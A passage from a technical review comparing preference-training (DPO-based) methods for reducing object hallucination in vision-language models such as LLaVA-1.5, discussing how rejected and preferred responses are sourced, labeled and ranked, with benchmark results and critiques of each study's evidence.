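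Inserting random objects into the rejected responses gave about half the benefit of inserting co-occurring objects, which are more likely mistakes. Some of the gain therefore comes from contrasting any false sentence with a true one. The model's own flawed descriptions worked as well as LLaVA's original tuning answers when used as the preferred responses. With either, 38.1% of captions still mentioned a wrong object.

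APASI can run for several rounds, each starting from the newly trained model. Lu and colleagues replaced 60% of sentences in the first round, 40% in the second and 20% in the third, reasoning that the comparison should become harder as the model improves. This lowered the share of captions with a wrong object to 31.7%. The evidence for the order is thin, because they compared the falling rate with constant and rising rates only on MM-Vet, a test of general abilities, where the falling rate gave the best final score. In a single round, replacing 20% of sentences was much better than replacing 60%, which left 46.4% of captions with a wrong object.

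The number of pairs mattered more. The share of captions with a wrong object was 46.0% with 6,000 pairs, 38.1% with 23,000, and 23.2% with 130,000, in a single round. But the F1 score on POPE, a benchmark of yes-or-no questions, fell from 85.9 to 85.0 in the largest run.

APASI avoids a mismatch between two writers' styles and keeps lengths similar by replacing sentences one for one. However, each false sentence begins with one of 21 fixed openings, most of them typical of how these models list objects. A model could use this as a shortcut, lowering the loss by writing fewer sentences that begin that way. Lu and colleagues did not test for this or report coverage.

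### Invented mistakes and the model's own

If the rejected response contains an error the model would never make, training lowers a probability that was already close to zero and may leave the mistakes the model does make as likely as before. This is the main objection to writing errors by hand or with another model, and one case of the broader question of whether training data must be on-policy.

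Object co-occurrence can help decide which hallucinations to write, since the objects LLaVA-1.5 hallucinates are largely predictable from the objects around them. However, it covers only one kind of mistake. A list of objects that appear with bicycles can suggest a traffic light or a helmet, but it doesn't predict when the model will miscount cars or put one on the wrong side of the road.

Other experiments directly compare invented errors with the model's own. Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) worked on video captions in *Mitigating Object and Action Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs via Self-Augmented Contrastive Alignment*. Their model writes a false caption without using the correct nouns and verbs, their synonyms, or more general terms, so at each step it has to use its most probable wrong word. If "bicycle" and "vehicle" are banned, it might choose "scooter". Training pulls the internal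 representation of a video toward that of its true caption and away from that of the false one, which is a different objective from DPO's.

These captions gave better results than false captions that GPT-4o wrote with a prompt like HALVA's. But adding them to the rest of the method raised the average F1 for objects, which combines accuracy and coverage, only from 37.0 to 37.9, and the F1 for actions from 29.9 to 30.0.

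POVID's results suggest the opposite, since training against hallucinations written by GPT-4V helped more than training against the model's own responses to noisy images. But those responses only approximate the mistakes the model makes on clear images.

### Sampling mistakes instead of writing them

The simplest way to collect a model's real mistakes is to let it answer several times and pick out the worst answer. *Vision-driven Preference Synthesis for Mitigating Hallucinations in VLMs* (Nam and Jeong, 2026) does this with a method called ViPSy, which adds a step to make the better answers more accurate. The model describes a photo eight times, and an image generator draws a new picture from each description. A larger vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, lists the objects each drawing shares with the original photo, then combines the eight lists into one hint.

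For the bicycle photo, the man, the bicycle and the car should appear in most of the drawings. If one description mentions a dog, its drawing will probably include one, but the original photo will not, so the hint should not mention it. The model in training then writes eight new answers from the photo and the hint, and Qwen2.5-VL-72B selects the most and least accurate. DPO trains the model on these pairs with the photo but not the hint, so users need neither the hint nor the image generator. The rejected answers contain ordinary mistakes. In one published example, the photo shows a street with a single bicycle, and the rejected answer puts the bicycle on the wrong side and adds a second one.

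The dataset has only 7,000 pairs, from Visual Genome images. Nam and Jeong compared the result with earlier methods on LLaVA-1.5-7B.

| Method | Source of the rejected response | Object HalBench, responses with a wrong object | AMBER, responses with a wrong object |
|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | – | 51.3% | 36.8% |
| HALVA | Swapped phrases | 41.3% | 33.3% |
| HA-DPO | Model's own errors, reworded by GPT-4 | 39.0% | 30.9% |
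| POVID | GPT-4V's insertions and noisy images | 31.6% | 28.7% |
| ViPSy | Worst of eight sampled answers | 4.0% | 9.6% |

HALVA and HA-DPO are close enough that their ranking depends on the test. Sarkar and colleagues found that HALVA had a lower object-level hallucination rate than HA-DPO on AMBER, while Nam and Jeong measured 6.8% for HALVA and 6.6% for HA-DPO.

The gap between ViPSy and the other three methods is too large to be noise, but the methods differ in several ways. ViPSy has a much newer judge, and it trains the image encoder and connector as well as the language model, whereas HALVA trains only the language model. Editing responses can also work much better than it did in those three methods. TPR, which Nam and Jeong class with the methods that alter responses, reached 11.0% on Object HalBench.

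Their controlled experiments are more informative. The average of five error rates from the two benchmarks was 25.2 for the untrained model and 3.7 for ViPSy. When they kept the hints and the judge but had another model write the eight answers, the average was 11.2 with Qwen2.5-VL-72B, 15.6 with GPT-5 mini and 16.0 with Qwen3-VL-30B. All three are stronger than LLaVA-1.5, but their answers made worse training data for it. This is the best evidence here that the source of the responses matters, though the experiments changed the source of the preferred answers as well as the rejected ones.

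Choosing between the model's own answers accounts for most of the gain, as the average was 7.1 without the hint. Hints from cropped, shifted or partly masked copies of the photo gave averages between 4.8 and 5.1, so the image generator accounts for about one further point. The choice of judge made little difference, as Qwen3-VL-30B and GPT-5 mini agreed with Qwen2.5-VL-72B's selections in 98.4% and 95.8% of cases, respectively.

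Nam and Jeong also report higher scores on tests of visual perception, including a rise from 23.3% to 30.6% on MMVP. That makes it less likely that the model just learned to say less, but their comparison leaves out AMBER's coverage score, which would measure this directly. Sampling also again requires a labeler that can tell good answers from bad ones, a requirement that writing errors on purpose was meant to avoid.

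## Ranking a model's own responses by checking their claims

To pick the best and worst of several sampled responses, a labeler has to find the errors in them, and open models do this poorly when they judge a long response in one go. In RLAIF-V, which Yu and colleagues introduced in 2024, the labeler instead answers short yes-or-no questions about the image, one at a time, and a count of its answers decides which response is better. The method needs no human labels and no commercial model.

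### From samples to preference pairs

The model being trained answers each prompt about an image several times, changing only the random seed. Because the answers come from one distribution and share a style, accuracy accounts for more of the difference between any two of them. An 8-billion-parameter text model then splits each answer into atomic claims (self-contained statements of a single fact), skipping opinions, and turns each claim into a yes-or-no question. The labeler receives the image with one question at a time and assigns probabilities to "yes" and "no". A claim is rejected if "no" is more probable.

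Suppose the model writes two captions for the bicycle photo. Caption A is "A man rides a bicycle past two parked cars while a dog runs beside him." Caption B is "A man rides a bicycle past one parked car, enjoying a pleasant afternoon." The check might go like this, with invented probabilities.

| Caption | Question | Yes | No | Rejected? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Is a man riding a bicycle? | 0.97 | 0.02 | no |
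| A | Are there two parked cars? | 0.38 | 0.60 | yes |
| A | Is a dog running beside the man? | 0.04 | 0.95 | yes |
| B | Is a man riding a bicycle? | 0.97 | 0.02 | no |
| B | Is there one parked car? | 0.81 | 0.17 | no |

A response's score is minus the number of its rejected claims, so A gets −2, B gets 0, and B is preferred. The pleasant afternoon is an opinion, so it produces no question. The second car and the dog each lower the score by one, even though the labeler rejected the car only narrowly and the dog with near certainty.

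Two answers to a prompt can form a pair only if their scores differ. Yu and colleagues keep at most two random pairs per prompt. They also drop pairs whose preferred response is too short, until the average lengths of preferred and rejected responses differ by less than one word. Without this filter, "A man rides a bicycle" would be preferred to caption A and teach the model to be brief.

DPO then trains the model on the pairs, with β = 0.1. Training changes the model's responses, so the pairs become outdated and the procedure repeats, for four rounds in total. In each new round, the updated model answers another 4,000 prompts, the labeler checks the new claims, and DPO runs again. On eight A100 GPUs, collecting the data for the 7B model took 48 hours and training took six.

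### Results with a stronger labeler and with none

Yu and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on judgments from LLaVA-NeXT-34B, a larger open model. In a second setup, OmniLMM-12B, another open model, labeled its own answers. In the table, Object HalBench gives the share of responses with a wrong object, and MMHal-Bench gives the share with any hallucination. People judged the MHumanEval responses.

| Model | Object HalBench | MHumanEval | MMHal-Bench |
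|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 54.5% | 67.1% | 63.5% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B with RLAIF-V | 10.5% | 44.5% | 32.3% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-34B, its labeler | 12.6% | 53.4% | 34.4% |
| OmniLMM-12B | 19.4% | 52.7% | 36.5% |
| OmniLMM-12B with RLAIF-V | 4.5% | 35.6% | 32.3% |
| GPT-4V | 13.6% | 45.9% | 28.1% |

The trained 7B model hallucinated less than its labeler on all three tests. This is possible because the labeler only had to answer one question at a time, which is easier than writing a long description without a mistake. The 7B model's score on MMStar, a test of general abilities, also rose from 33.3 to 35.4.

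Object errors fell far more than other errors. After training, people still found some hallucination in 65 of the 7B model's 146 MHumanEval responses. OmniLMM's improvement on MMHal-Bench amounts to four answers out of 96.

### Checking claims against scoring whole responses

To test whether splitting the responses matters, Yu and colleagues had the same labeler score each response as a whole, using a long prompt that lists several criteria. They also tried a smaller labeler and the preference data from VL-Feedback, in which GPT-4V rated whole responses. People checked how often the preferred response in a pair was at least as good as the rejected one.

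| How the labels were made | Pairs people agreed with | Object HalBench after training |
|---|---|---|
| Claim checks by LLaVA-NeXT-34B | 96.7% | 20.6% |
| Claim checks by OmniLMM-12B | 90.0% | 33.0% |
| Whole-response scores | 66.7% | 53.1% |
| GPT-4V's ratings (VL-Feedback) | 92.3% | 37.9% |

Training on the whole-response scores barely moved the model from its original 54.5%. A pair of equally good responses counts as agreement, so random labels might achieve close to 66.7%. The agreement figures are rough. The figures for the three open labelers are all consistent with a sample of 30 pairs, and if that was the sample size, 96.7% and 90.0% differ by only two pairs. However, the hallucination rates support the same ordering of the three labelers.

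GPT-4V's ratings do not fit that ordering. People agreed with them slightly more often than with OmniLMM's claim checks, but the model trained on them hallucinated more. The responses GPT-4V rated in VL-Feedback came from a dozen models, which may have mattered more than label quality.

Yu and colleagues compared two ways of scoring a response: counting its rejected claims, and dividing that count by the total number of claims. Suppose one caption makes ten claims and the labeler rejects two, while another makes three and the labeler rejects one. The second caption ranks higher by count, but the first ranks higher by rate (20% rejected against 33%). People agreed with 96.7% of the pairs built from counts and 83.3% of those built from rates. After training on the count-based pairs, 13.3% of the model's Object HalBench responses had a wrong object, compared with 27.1% after training on the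 rate-based pairs. Counting therefore works better against hallucination, but it also favors responses that make fewer claims.

### Sampled answers against human corrections

Human corrections should make excellent training data because a person has found and fixed every error. Yu and colleagues compared them with sampled pairs by training LLaVA-1.5-7B three times on the prompts from the RLHF-V dataset.

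| Preferred response | Rejected response | Object HalBench | AMBER yes-or-no accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human correction | Original response from the dataset | 28.5% | 76.4% |
| LLaVA-1.5's better sample | LLaVA-1.5's worse sample | 10.1% | 80.1% |
| Human correction | LLaVA-1.5's worse sample | 25.7% | 73.3% |

The third run is the most informative because it replaces only the preferred responses, and Yu and colleagues say the replacements are more accurate. The model still learned much less from the replacements than from its own better samples. Yu and colleagues suspect that the human-corrected text introduced shallow differences in wording, which the model learned instead of accuracy.

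The result is weak evidence about human labels in general, because the public release of the RLHF-V data contains no responses from LLaVA-1.5. Muffin wrote 38.7% of the responses, the original LLaVA wrote 28.8%, and three other models wrote the rest. A fairer test would have people correct LLaVA-1.5's own answers. There is some evidence that pairs can help a model that did not write them. Pairs from OmniLMM's first round reduced hallucinations in four other models, sometimes by more than in OmniLMM itself.

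### Using the trained model to pick its best answer

DPO also produces a reward, which Yu and colleagues use for best-of-N selection. All N answers share a prompt, so the Z(x) term cancels, as it does in training, and the log ratio alone can rank them.

The log ratio is a sum over tokens, which can favor short answers. If training has lowered the log-probability of a typical token by 0.02, a 100-token caption scores −2 and a 50-token caption −1, even if they are equally accurate. Yu and colleagues therefore divide by the number of tokens:

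score(y) = (β/T) · log[p(y|x)/p₀(y|x)],

where T is the length of the response. They tested both versions by picking the best of 64 answers from LLaVA-1.5-7B, with OmniLMM's trained and reference versions supplying the scores. The plain sum picked answers that were 7.7 words shorter than an ordinary sample, and the average picked answers 3.9 words longer. The average has a weakness of its own, since many harmless words can dilute the effect of one invented dog.

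Picking the best of 32 answers lowered the trained 7B model's hallucination rate from 10.5% to 6.8% on Object HalBench and from 44.5% to 39.7% on MHumanEval. For the 12B model, picking the best of 16 lowered the MHumanEval rate from 35.6% to 29.5% but made no difference on Object HalBench, where only 4.5% of responses still had a wrong object.

### GPT-4V's ratings of whole responses

Before RLAIF-V, the obvious way to automate ranking was to use the strongest model available as the judge, as Li, Xie and colleagues (2023) did in *Silkie*. They collected about 80,000 prompts and had four models, drawn at random from a pool of 12, answer each one. Given the image, GPT-4V rated every answer from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, faithfulness to the image, and ethics. In each pair, they preferred the answer with the higher average rating, and they left out ties.

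Averaging the ratings can hide a hallucination, because an answer rated 5 for helpfulness, 2 for faithfulness and 5 for ethics has the same average as one rated 3, 4 and 5. The helpfulness and faithfulness ratings also had very similar distributions, and Li and colleagues suspect that GPT-4V's rating of an answer's helpfulness influenced its rating of the answer's faithfulness. GPT-4V was also one of the 12 models being rated, and it gave its own answers an average of 4.70, compared with 3.98 for the next best model. Some of that gap may come from a preference for its own style.

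Li and colleagues first reported that people agreed with GPT-4V on 83.1% of 100 comparisons. Li, Xie and colleagues (2024) repeated the check on 200 comparisons in *VLFeedback*, a fuller account of the project, and found 76% agreement, the same rate at which people agreed with each other. Judgments of overall quality apparently depend on taste in about a quarter of cases, whereas a factual question, such as whether a photo contains a dog, usually has a right answer.

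GPT-4V's ratings carried useful information. Li and colleagues trained Qwen-VL-Chat on them with DPO, which raised its score on the perception part of MME, a test of general abilities, from 1,439 to 1,540. Training on preferences set by two crude rules lowered the score, to 1,334 when the rule always preferred the longest answer and to 1,210 when it always preferred GPT-4V's own answer. The ratings had a more modest effect on hallucination. The MMHal-Bench score rose from 2.89 to 3.02, and Yu and colleagues later measured a fall from 40.4% to 27.1% on Object HalBench. The ratings were cheap, at $0.004 per prompt.

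### A model that scores its own sentences

Zhou, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrated Self-Rewarding Vision Language Models*, do without a separate labeler. In their method, called CSR, LLaVA-1.5 builds its responses sentence by sentence. At each step it writes several candidate sentences, and the procedure scores them and continues from both the highest- and the lowest-scoring ones. The finished response with the highest total becomes the preferred one, and the response with the lowest total becomes the rejected one. The score for a sentence s is

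R(s) = λ · R_I(s) + (1 − λ) · R_T(s).

R_T is the probability the model gives the sentence, which is the product of its token probabilities. It measures the model's confidence, which can be high even when the sentence mentions a second car that isn't there. R_I measures how well the sentence matches the image. It is 100 times the cosine similarity between CLIP's vectors for the image and the sentence, with negative values set to zero.

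The two parts are on very different scales. A 15-token sentence with a probability of 0.8 per token has an R_T of 0.035, while a cosine similarity of 0.25 gives an R_I of 25. As the formula stands, λ has to be very small for the model's own probability to have any influence. Neither part can be negative, so each added sentence raises a response's total, even if that sentence is inaccurate.

Three rounds of training on about 13,000 prompts reduced the share of LLaVA-1.5-7B's captions with a wrong object from 48.8% to 21.0%. Zhou and colleagues also averaged the model's results over ten benchmarks. The average rose from 66.6 before training to 68.5 with only the model's own probability as the score, 67.5 with only the CLIP score, and 72.4 with both.

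For comparison, they had the model rate its own responses without CLIP, which lowered the caption error rate to 24.0%. This is hard to reconcile with Yu and colleagues' finding that whole-response scores from an open model are nearly useless. The two experiments used different tests, prompts and training schedules, and nobody seems to have compared the two methods directly. The CLIP score made a larger difference with the 13B model. The error rate fell from 48.3% to 28.0% with it and to 37.0% without it.

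### Ranking by an object detector

The labeler doesn't have to be a language model. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs via Object-aware Preference Optimization* (Compagnoni, Caffagni et al., 2025) ranks responses with CHAIR, the measure most of the field uses for testing. In its method, CHAIR-DPO, an object detector lists the things it finds in the image, the model writes two answers, and the answer with the lower share of wrong objects is preferred. For the bicycle photo, the detector should list a person, a bicycle and a car. Caption B then beats caption A only because caption A includes the dog, since CHAIR ignores the number of cars.

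The score is so coarse that nearly 90% of the pairs tied. Compagnoni and colleagues discarded the ties, which left about 70,000 pairs for LLaVA-1.5-7B. Keeping the ties and labeling them at random also worked, but somewhat less well in most tests. With β = 0.2, for example, 11.3% of Object HalBench responses mentioned a wrong object when the ties were kept and 8.6% when they were discarded, compared with 47.4% for the untrained model.

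The training and the test look for the same 80 kinds of object with the same list of synonyms, so the test alone doesn't show whether the gain extends to other objects. But the share of AMBER descriptions with a wrong object also fell, from 35.0% to 14.7%. AMBER has its own images and a longer list of objects, so the gain extends at least to objects in general. The detector can also cause errors. If it misses a small car in the background, a caption that correctly mentions the car counts as hallucinated.

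### Combining the best claims from many answers

These methods all rank complete answers, and even the best one may contain errors. *Systematic Reward Gap Optimization for Mitigating VLM Hallucinations* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses claim checks to build better and worse answers than the model wrote. The method is called topic-level preference rewriting (TPR), and an earlier version was called TPO.

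The model writes ten answers about an image and splits them into claims, as in RLAIF-V. It then groups the claims by topic. Two claims share a topic if the model judges that their texts match and CLIP links them to similar parts of the image. The CLIP condition separates claims about two different cars. For the bicycle photo, one topic might hold "one parked car", "two parked cars" and "a parked truck". To get more alternatives, the model also answers open questions such as "How many cars are parked there?" A labeler, LLaVA-NeXT-34B, answers a yes-or-no question about each alternative, and the alternative's score is the probability of "yes" minus the probability of "no". The preferred response takes the highest-scoring claim on every topic, and the rejected response takes the lowest. The model then works the chosen claims into one of its original answers so that the text reads naturally.

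He and colleagues compared ways of building 8,000 pairs for LLaVA-1.5-7B.

| How the pairs were built | Object HalBench |
|---|---|
| Best and worst claim on each topic, worked into the text | 5.9% |
| Same, but the claims pasted in without rewriting | 35.5% |
| Same, but claims chosen at random | 29.7% |
| Whole answers ranked by claim checks | 9.7% |
| Whole answers ranked without splitting them | 25.5% |
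| Preferred answer rewritten by a larger model | 11.3% |

Ranking responses by checking their claims, a method close to RLAIF-V, gets most of the benefit. TPR improves on it by about 11 responses out of 300. Pasting the claims in without smoothing the text ruins the result, which is further evidence that awkward wording in the training data can matter more than factual accuracy.

With 20,000 pairs, the rate fell from 53.6% to 4.0%, or to 3.4% when the last 40% of the pairs used rejected claims that were less obviously wrong. Both are well below the 11.0% that Nam and Jeong measured.

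### Mistakes that the labeler does not see

Checking claims works only if the labeler is more accurate than the model, and the two often have similar weaknesses. Suppose an image shows one parked car, but both the model and the labeler count two. Captions that differ only in the number of cars may then get the same score and form no preference pair, so training doesn't correct the mistake. If the labeler rejects "one parked car", the pair favors the wrong caption and training reinforces the error. More rounds with the same labeler don't help, since it keeps making the same mistakes.

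The overlap is greatest when a model labels itself. CSR scores sentences with the same CLIP encoder that LLaVA-1.5 uses to process images, so a detail the encoder loses is missing from both the response and the check. He and colleagues tried TPR with LLaVA-1.5-7B as its own labeler. Object errors fell almost as much as with the larger labeler, to 5.8% of Object HalBench responses. On MMHal-Bench, which also covers other kinds of error, the hallucination rate fell only from 51.0% to 44.8%, while the larger labeler brought it down to 31.2%. A model can apparently catch its own invented objects fairly well, but it catches far fewer of its other errors. OmniLMM's small gain on MMHal-Bench fits this pattern, although human judges found a clear improvement in its MHumanEval responses.

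Stronger labelers make these mistakes too. *When Repair Accuracy Misleads* (2026) tests a committee of three models that answers yes-or-no questions about an image by majority vote. The test set was 100 apparent failures of a vision-language model that people had audited, and 45 of them were real errors. The committee missed a third of these 45, mostly because the majority rejected a recorded answer that was correct. According to Yu and colleagues, GPT-4V is often wrong about which objects exist in an image and how many there are.

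### Claims that yes-or-no questions check badly

Some claims are easier to turn into clear questions than others. "Is there a dog?" is clear, but "Is there one parked car?" is ambiguous because a labeler could reasonably answer "yes" when there are two. Negative statements are also hard to convert. Yu and colleagues' prompt for rewriting claims includes an instruction to keep words such as "not", which turns "There is no dog" into "Is there no dog?", and either "yes" or "no" might mean that the photo has no dog. In the 100 audited failures, wrong answers in the source data were most common for attributes, so the right answer may be hard to determine even before a model checks the claim.

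Counts and positions remained the weakest areas in He and colleagues' tests. On RefoMB, Yu and colleagues' benchmark of long image descriptions, LLaVA-1.5 scored 16.7% on quantities and 14.3% on spatial relations before preference training. Adding subtler errors to the rejected responses raised TPR's scores in these categories by 20.8 and 35.7 points over the version without them. These gains are measured on few questions, since RefoMB has only 360 across all categories.

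The check does not test opinions. For example, one published RLAIF-V 7B description of people riding on a truck comments on the "lively and vibrant vibe" and ends with a remark about the overall atmosphere. Such remarks can pad a response without risk of being marked wrong, and they count toward the length that the filter balances.

### Omissions cost nothing

Ranking responses by their number of rejected claims penalizes false claims but does not reward true ones. If an image shows a man riding a bicycle past a parked car, "A man rides a bicycle" and "A man rides a bicycle past one parked car" tie with no rejected claims, although the second is the better caption. Balancing the number of words does not fix this, because a caption can be just as long and mention fewer things. Lee (2026), in *Say Less, Hallucinate Less?*, found that RLAIF-V, CSR and CHAIR-DPO all made LLaVA-1.5-7B name fewer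 of the objects in the image, although RLAIF-V's captions did not get shorter.

Topic-level rewriting could in principle add correct details from the other nine answers. But in two of He and colleagues' published examples, the preferred response is just the original with details removed. One omits two people and a bowl from the description of a table with pizzas on it, and the other omits the umbrellas from the description of a crowd.

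The pipeline in *Aligning with Your Own Voice* first removes or replaces the hallucinated parts of a response, then adds visual details the response had left out. Because these additions can also be wrong, it checks the new text for hallucinations again. The model rewrites any text that fails, up to three times for the 7B model and five for the 13B model. The training data excludes responses that still fail.

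## Whether training pairs must resemble the model's own output

In several experiments, LLaVA-1.5 learned more from its own sampled answers than from answers written by people or stronger models. To explain this, Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO* that DPO cannot teach a response the reference model would almost never write, because it keeps the trained model close to the reference model. Their method, OPA-DPO (on-policy alignment DPO), makes the better responses likely before DPO begins.

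Under one definition, a response is on-policy if its probability under the reference model is above a small threshold. Such a threshold is hard to set for whole responses. Even if the model gives every token a probability of 80%, a 100-token response has a probability of about 2 in 10 billion. The accompanying measurements therefore use the average log-probability per token.

### Why an unlikely response might be hard to learn

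The argument starts from the penalty β · KL(p ‖ p₀) in the objective DPO shares with reinforcement learning. Each response y contributes p(y|x) · log[p(y|x)/p₀(y|x)] to the divergence. If p₀(y|x) approaches zero while p(y|x) does not, this term grows without limit. Yang and colleagues conclude that a model trained under this objective can "never" learn such a response. They exempt PPO, which trains on the model's own responses.

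The conclusion holds only in the limit. A language model gives every token some probability above zero, and the penalty grows slowly, with the logarithm of the ratio. Suppose the reference model answers "one" to the question about parked cars once in a million times, and "two" otherwise. Raising "one" to 50% produces a divergence of 6.2, which subtracts 0.62 points of reward at β = 0.1, the value Yang and colleagues use. By the formula for the best model, "one" reaches 50% once its reward is 1.38 points higher than that of "two", which corresponds to labelers preferring "one" only 80% of the time.

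The penalty matters more when the whole response is unfamiliar. If each token of a 100-token response is e² (7.4) times less likely than the tokens the model would normally write, the log-probabilities of the two responses differ by 200. The unfamiliar response then needs a 20-point lead to become as likely as the model's own. A minimal correction is much easier to learn. If it changes four tokens, each to one that is ten times less likely, the difference is 9.2 and the required lead is 0.92 points.

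The other part of the argument concerns training itself. The gradient of the DPO loss for one pair is

−β · σ(−β · margin) · [∇ log p(y⁺|x) − ∇ log p(y⁻|x)],

where the margin is the difference between the two log ratios. The factor σ(−β · margin) sets how strongly the pair still affects the model. It starts at 0.5 because the margin starts at zero. Yang and colleagues argue that one update can raise the log ratio of an unlikely response so much that this factor drops toward zero, while the response is still too improbable for the model to generate.

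The effect is mild for a one-word answer. If training raises the probability of "one" from one in a million to one in a thousand, the margin is about 6.9 and the factor falls only to 0.33. The effect can be severe for a long response because the margin adds up over tokens. If training raises the log-probability of each of 100 tokens by 0.5, the margin is 50 and the factor falls to 0.007, although each token is only 1.65 times as likely as before. The argument therefore applies better to fully rewritten descriptions than to small corrections.

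Later papers have made the claim more strongly. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *P²-DPO*, call it "mathematically impossible" to learn responses that the reference model would never generate. They reason that the log ratio of such a response goes to infinity as its reference probability approaches zero. But the model being trained starts as a copy of the reference model, so the log ratio starts at zero no matter how unlikely the response is.

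In *Optimizing LVLMs with On-Policy Data for Effective Hallucination Mitigation*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025) consider a model whose most probable next word is "two", which is wrong. Suppose the model takes a training step on a response from another source that has "one" in that position. They prove that "two" will remain more probable than every other accurate word, such as "a", but their proof leaves open whether "one" will overtake it. They also assume that the model is trained by imitation, with no rejected response to make "two" less probable.

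### Three sources of preference pairs

Yang and colleagues sort earlier DPO methods by where their pairs come from and find a weakness in each kind.

| Source of the pairs | Methods | Weakness, according to Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Errors inserted into an accurate response | POVID, HALVA | The errors are not the model's own, so its usual mistakes stay likely |
| Errors corrected in a model's response | RLHF-V, HA-DPO, HSA-DPO | The corrected response is unlikely under the model |
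| Two responses sampled from the model | RLAIF-V | Both responses may contain the same error, so training needs more data and several rounds |

RLAIF-V's lead over most of the other methods has been cited as evidence that training pairs must resemble the model's own output. In the cited tests on LLaVA-1.5-7B, 16.2% of RLAIF-V's AMBER descriptions contained a wrong object, compared with 34.3% for POVID and 35.6% for HA-DPO. But these methods also differ in the amount of data, the labeler and the number of rounds. HSA-DPO also does far better than this view would suggest, since it trains on corrected responses, yet its rate of 13.4% on the 13B model is close to OPA-DPO's 12.8%.

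### Making corrections likely before DPO

OPA-DPO tries to combine expert corrections with responses to which the model assigns high probability. Yang and colleagues took 4,800 prompts from RLAIF-V's data, with that dataset's preferred responses as reference answers, and had LLaVA-1.5 write its own response to each prompt. GPT-4V then compared each response with the image and the reference answer, scored every sentence from 1 to 4, and fixed the errors with as few changes as possible. GPT-4V also makes mistakes, and the published example of its feedback contains hallucinations.

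A short supervised step then trains the model for two passes through the data to imitate both the reference answers and the corrected responses. The resulting model is both the starting point and the reference model for DPO, so a correction such as "one parked car" is no longer unlikely when DPO begins. DPO then trains the model for four passes to prefer the reference answer and the corrected response over its original response. The loss also includes an anchor that keeps the preferred responses from becoming less likely, and a term that compares the intact image with a partly masked copy.

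The DPO step weights each sentence by GPT-4V's score. Yang and colleagues say they want to focus training on the errors and their corrections, but their published weights are highest for accurate sentences (2.5) and lowest for completely wrong ones (1.0). Removing these weights, along with similar ones for image-recognition errors, raised the share of Object HalBench responses with a wrong object from 13.0% to 17.0% on the 7B model.

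### Results with and without the supervised step

Yang and colleagues also ran each step without the other.

| Model | Training | AMBER, responses with a wrong object | AMBER coverage | Object HalBench, responses with a wrong object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | None | 34.7% | 51.6% | 55.7% |
| 7B | Supervised step only | 23.2% | 52.8% | 28.0% |
| 7B | DPO only | 22.6% | 48.0% | 23.0% |
| 7B | Both | 11.6% | 47.9% | 13.0% |
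| 13B | None | 31.8% | 51.9% | 51.0% |
| 13B | Supervised step only | 21.4% | 54.1% | 31.3% |
| 13B | DPO only | 27.5% | 50.4% | 32.7% |
| 13B | Both | 12.8% | 48.3% | 16.3% |

Adding the supervised step roughly halved the errors that remained after DPO alone. But the models also learned a lot from the corrections with DPO alone, which cut the 7B model's Object HalBench errors by more than half. The combination could also work better only because each step helps independently. If each step removed the same proportion of errors in combination as it does alone, error rates would fall to 15.1% on AMBER and 11.6% on Object HalBench for the 7B model, and to 18.5% and 20.1% for the 13B model. The actual results are better than these estimates in three of the four cases, most clearly on the 13B model, so the supervised step probably makes DPO more effective.

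Yang and colleagues also measured how far each step moved the 7B model on 200 heavily corrected responses. DPO alone barely raised the probability of these responses, and the model's average divergence from its starting point was 0.039 per token. The supervised step produced a divergence of 0.276, and running DPO afterward added only 0.025. They take this as evidence that the penalty limits how far DPO moves the model. However, the DPO step used a learning rate 20 times lower than the supervised step, which would limit its movement whatever the pairs contained.

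These measurements suggest that much of DPO's benefit came from making the model's original errors less likely, since the corrected responses became barely more likely. If so, having the model generate the rejected response may matter more than having it generate the preferred one.

With only 600 samples, OPA-DPO hallucinated less than most of the other methods in the comparison. Comparing sample counts somewhat overstates its efficiency, because its reference answers come from RLAIF-V's pipeline and GPT-4V has to correct every response. Nam and Jeong later tested the 7B models trained with OPA-DPO and RLAIF-V and found wrong objects in 8.6% of Object HalBench responses for each. OPA-DPO did slightly better on AMBER, at 13.7% against 15.8%. On MMHal-Bench, which covers more kinds of error, Yang and colleagues measured a higher hallucination rate for their own OPA-DPO (45%) than for RLAIF-V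 (38%).

OPA-DPO also lowered coverage by about four points on both models, although the supervised step alone had raised it. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the trained model avoids uncertain statements and may leave out ambiguous details.

### Hints instead of corrections

*Reflective Preference Optimization (RPO)* (Zhao and Li, 2025) addresses a weakness of self-sampled pairs, whose two responses often share a style and the same mistakes. The model first answers a prompt. GPT-4V then compares the answer with a reference answer and writes a short hint, such as "focus on the object color in the image", and the model answers again with the hint in its instructions. The second answer becomes the preferred response and the first the rejected one. For the bicycle photo, the hint might tell the model to count the cars again.

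Zhao and Li call these pairs strictly on-policy because the same model writes both answers. However, DPO trains the model without the hint, and an answer that is likely with the hint may be unlikely without it. Zhao and Li therefore add a loss term that brings the model's predictions without the hint closer to its predictions with it, and an anchor that protects the probability of the reference answer.

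One study compared the divergence between preferred and rejected responses under three ways of building pairs from the same rejected responses. The average divergence was 0.293 for RPO, 0.172 for self-sampled pairs and 0.153 for corrected pairs. The study interprets a larger divergence as a stronger training signal, but differences in wording would also increase it.

With 4,000 samples, RPO's results on LLaVA-1.5-7B were slightly better than those reported for OPA-DPO. The model named a wrong object in 10.5% of responses on AMBER and 12.5% on Object HalBench, and its coverage was 49.5%. The improvement in coverage was larger on the 13B model, at 53.3% against OPA-DPO's 48.3%. Without hints, the 7B model's wrong-object rate on AMBER rose to 14.5% and its coverage fell to 46.4%. Hints from Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model, worked nearly as well as GPT-4V's, with a wrong-object rate of 11.0%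 on AMBER.

### How much a model learns from outside responses

Several experiments replaced the model's own responses with responses from another source and kept most of the training the same. These experiments test Yang and colleagues' claim more directly than comparisons between complete methods do.

| Experiment | What changed | Measure | Before | Outside responses | Model's own responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
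| Yu and colleagues (2025) | Preferred response | Object HalBench, responses with a wrong object | 48.7% | 24.3% | 13.7% |
| Zhao and Li | Preferred response | AMBER, responses with a wrong object | 34.7% | 16.1% | 10.5% |

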